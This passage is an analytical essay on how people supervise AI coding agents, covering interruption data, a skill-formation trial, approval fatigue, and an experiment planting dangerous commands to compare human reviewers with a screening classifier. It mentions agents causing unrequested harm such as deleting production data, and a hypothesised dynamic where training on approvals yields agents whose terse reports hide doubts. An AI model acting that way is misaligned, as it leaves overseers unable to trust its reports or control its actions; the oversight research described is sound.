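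Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each step before the agent takes it, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible for software, because programmers can test the result and undo many mistakes. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked (32% of cases).

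But people who trusted the agent too much could produce the same figures. They might switch on auto-approval, glance at the screen now and then, and interrupt only when a problem was obvious. In 17% of cases, users interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, which a person can notice without checking whether its work is correct.

Experienced users interrupt more often per turn than new users, but they may interrupt less often per action. Suppose a new user's turns contain 10 actions on average and an experienced user's contain 30. In 100 turns, the new user interrupts 5 times in 1,000 actions and the experienced user 9 times in 3,000, or 3 times per 1,000. The experienced user's rate per action is lower whenever their turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions as the new user's. New users can also stop the agent by refusing a prompt, which the interruption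 rate does not appear to count.

The comparison was also between different people. It covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February, so anyone in it with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to leave the agent alone from the beginning, and people who disliked working this way may have quit long before that point. Researchers could check this by following the same users from their tenth session to their 750th. Anthropic mentions two further explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

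Even a complete record of interruptions would not show how many errors people missed. Interrupting 9% of turns is good supervision if the agent goes wrong in 10% of them, and poor if it goes wrong in 30%. To find out, researchers would have to plant known errors, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage X-rays, and compare the share caught by new and experienced users.

Anthropic also found that on its public programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. People supervise complex tasks less closely because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. This is concerning because complex work is also the hardest to judge.

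### Learning a new library with and without AI

A programmer who supervises an agent must be able to read code and find out why it fails. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether people still learn these skills when an AI assistant helps them.

The 52 participants had all used the programming language Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. In the first, they wrote a timer that printed a message every second while other parts of the program ran. In the second, they wrote a function to retrieve records and deal with any that were missing. Half worked alone, and the other half had a chat assistant that could see their code and, if asked, write a complete solution. The experimenters asked everyone to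 work as fast as they could.

Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. The group that had worked without AI averaged 67%, and the AI group averaged 50%. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could be from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The measured gap was widest on the debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which may have taught them how to find faults.

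The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so the time limit probably hid some of the assistant's advantage. But several people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six groups:

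| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
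| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, so these scores don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. To test whether it does, an experimenter would have to assign people at random to ask for explanations or not.

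The AI group in this trial learned less of a new skill, as Bainbridge feared later generations of plant operators would, but nobody lost an existing skill. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure how much either group remembered a month later.

The assistant in the trial was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. People had to ask it for code and put the answer into their program, whereas a coding agent edits the program itself. In *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), Anthropic says it expects agents to affect learning more. That seems likely, since an agent leaves the user fewer reasons to think about the code, but the trial did not test it.

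Unassisted performance is hard to measure. In two of the pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could check the screen recordings.

### Experienced programmers and long-term skill

The longest record of programmers' skill comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce limits on AI use, so two people with the same results there may have very different skills. The study therefore linked the users to the entry lists of two international contests that forbid AI and supervise competitors in person. The patterns were consistent with those contests admitting people who used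 AI to support their practice and excluding people who used it in place of practice. However, the programmers chose how to use AI, and stronger ones may have preferred to work problems out for themselves.

Experienced programmers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer with the tools than without. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to how they affect speed in 2026. The misjudgment still matters because much of the research on experienced programmers relies on self-reports.

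In one such survey, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 331 developers at Microsoft described what AI lets them do. Faster work on familiar tasks was the most common theme, at 45%, but 36.9% described doing work they previously could not do. This is a benefit, but it makes supervision harder, because someone who could not have written the code without AI is also less likely to notice what is wrong with it. The researchers argue that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers' judgement has to keep up.

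Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 51% said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. It is unknown whether this is enough to maintain their skills, because none of these studies tested experienced programmers without AI both before they began using agents and after months of use. The study of Polish endoscopists made that kind of comparison, but changes in patients and workload made the result hard to interpret.

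### Careful with code, careless with commands

Reviewing an agent's code takes a lot of effort. In Wu's survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

About half of the developers said they carefully review most or all of that code. Of these, 61% often approved prompts for at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

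Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review when prompts did appear. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents.

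Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines have changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without careful review. Inspecting diffs may give people something concrete to compare with the request, or careful people may both inspect diffs and review actions closely.

All of these are self-reports, and people may not know how they review code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Their behaviour differed from their stated intentions.

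### Approval fatigue and automatic screening

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Nearly all the commands may be safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading the prompts. If 99% of the commands were safe, a user who approved 97% would be refusing some safe ones.

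Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with a known danger. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on code that was not their own. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. A classifier model that checks each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

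Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the decline may reflect a general reluctance to refuse commands, as it can with airport screeners. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, who might do better.

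In the experiment, human approval would have added little to the classifier. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%). At their usual rate, people would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, which fits the earlier point that a better machine tends to leave subtler failures for its supervisor.

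Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that automatic screening is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many dangerous commands an agent attempts. An agent with automatic screening would have to attempt nearly eight times as many as one with human approval before more got through. Agents do take more actions in longer sessions with fewer interruptions, but probably not eight times as many.

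Results from real use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a working database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic screening. Users had chosen their own settings, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Flagged sessions are also not typical, so these are not the rates for ordinary use.

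On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic screening, called auto mode, the default on most of its individual and team plans. A classifier blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

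With this change, users no longer have to read routine commands. Those who were approving them by reflex lose little practice, but those who were reading them properly lose more, because routine commands show what an agent normally does.

Screening could also help programmers take the remaining prompts seriously. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous. Someone who reviews every command sees a dangerous one once in every 100 prompts. If a classifier forwards only 30 suspicious commands for approval, including 9 of the dangerous ones, the rate rises to 30 in every 100. Research on rare targets suggests that people would then be more willing to refuse. However, they would never see the tenth dangerous command, and they might assume that any command they were not asked about was safe.

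### Do agents wear down their supervisors?

Mitchell and colleagues would object that better screening leaves the main problem unsolved. They argue that people keep their judgement by looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and working things out, and that agents take away the opportunities to do these things.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this loss of judgement could reinforce itself. Developers of AI systems often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well, and may train the system on those approvals. Suppose one version of an agent ends its work with a list of three doubts, while another reports briefly that everything is done. An alert programmer may prefer the first, but a tired one will probably approve the second more readily. Training on those approvals would produce agents whose work is easier to approve without thinking, although nobody intended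 this. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

Some of their remedies change the agent, which could ask programmers to write down their own view before it shows its recommendation, or finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that people make fewer but better-informed decisions. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between jobs, and have someone other than the person who benefits from the work approve it. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give anyone who misses them a break, a different task or more training. Programmers would also regularly work without AI.

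Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike such measures and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. People may also learn to pass the checks without paying attention. If an employer timed how long programmers looked at each prompt, some would wait a few seconds before clicking, as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

The paper answers several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that people judge the results a search engine returns, but are supposed to authorise an agent's actions as they happen. It adds that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

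A more serious objection comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, even early in a session. If people did that badly before they had time to tire, breaks and rotations could help only a little, whereas the classifier helped a great deal. On this view, companies should give such tasks to machines instead of trying to preserve human attention for work that people never did well.

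That is a convincing case against asking people to approve every command, but it doesn't extend to everything a programmer supervises. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, so the classifier had a right answer to find. Whether the agent has correctly fixed the shop's double charges depends on what the shop intended, and the agent's own tests may rest on the same misunderstanding as its code. To check the fix, the programmer needs to understand the payment system and be able to debug it, and the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind in debugging. Someone also has to work out why the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for whatever doesn't need human judgement, so the two positions are compatible. The objection doesn't refute their case for unaided practice, but that case still lacks a trial showing that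 such practice makes programmers better at supervising agents.

### Help that adapts to the programmer

Some products already have modes designed to help users understand the work. Anthropic mentions Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code and a Study Mode in ChatGPT, but doesn't say whether they estimate what a particular user already knows. A mode that users have to turn on may also miss the people who need it most, because someone in a hurry has little reason to choose it.

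Claude Code does adapt to the task and to its own behaviour. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. An agent that adapted to its user would explain a database change to someone who had never seen one and skip the explanation for someone who had made hundreds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest in one sentence that an agent could assess its user's behaviour to decide how to engage with them, but they do not describe how this would work.

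Approvals would be a poor basis for such an estimate. Suppose programmers approve 98% of the changes they understand and 96% of those they don't. If the agent starts with a 50% estimate that the programmer understands a change, an approval raises it only to 50.5%. The agent would learn far more by asking the programmer what the change will do. If programmers who understand the change answer correctly 90% of the time and the others guess correctly 30% of the time, one right answer raises the estimate from 50% to 75%.

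If the answers were poor, the agent could then explain more or leave the next small fix to the programmer. It would also need the programmer to do occasional work without its help, as drivers did for the learnability scores, because a programmer who can explain a finished change may not be able to find the fault that made it necessary. To test the idea, two groups of programmers could use the same agent and do the same amount of unaided work, one group on a fixed schedule and the other when their answers suggested they needed it. After several months, both groups would debug unfamiliar code without the agent and review the agent's output for planted errors.
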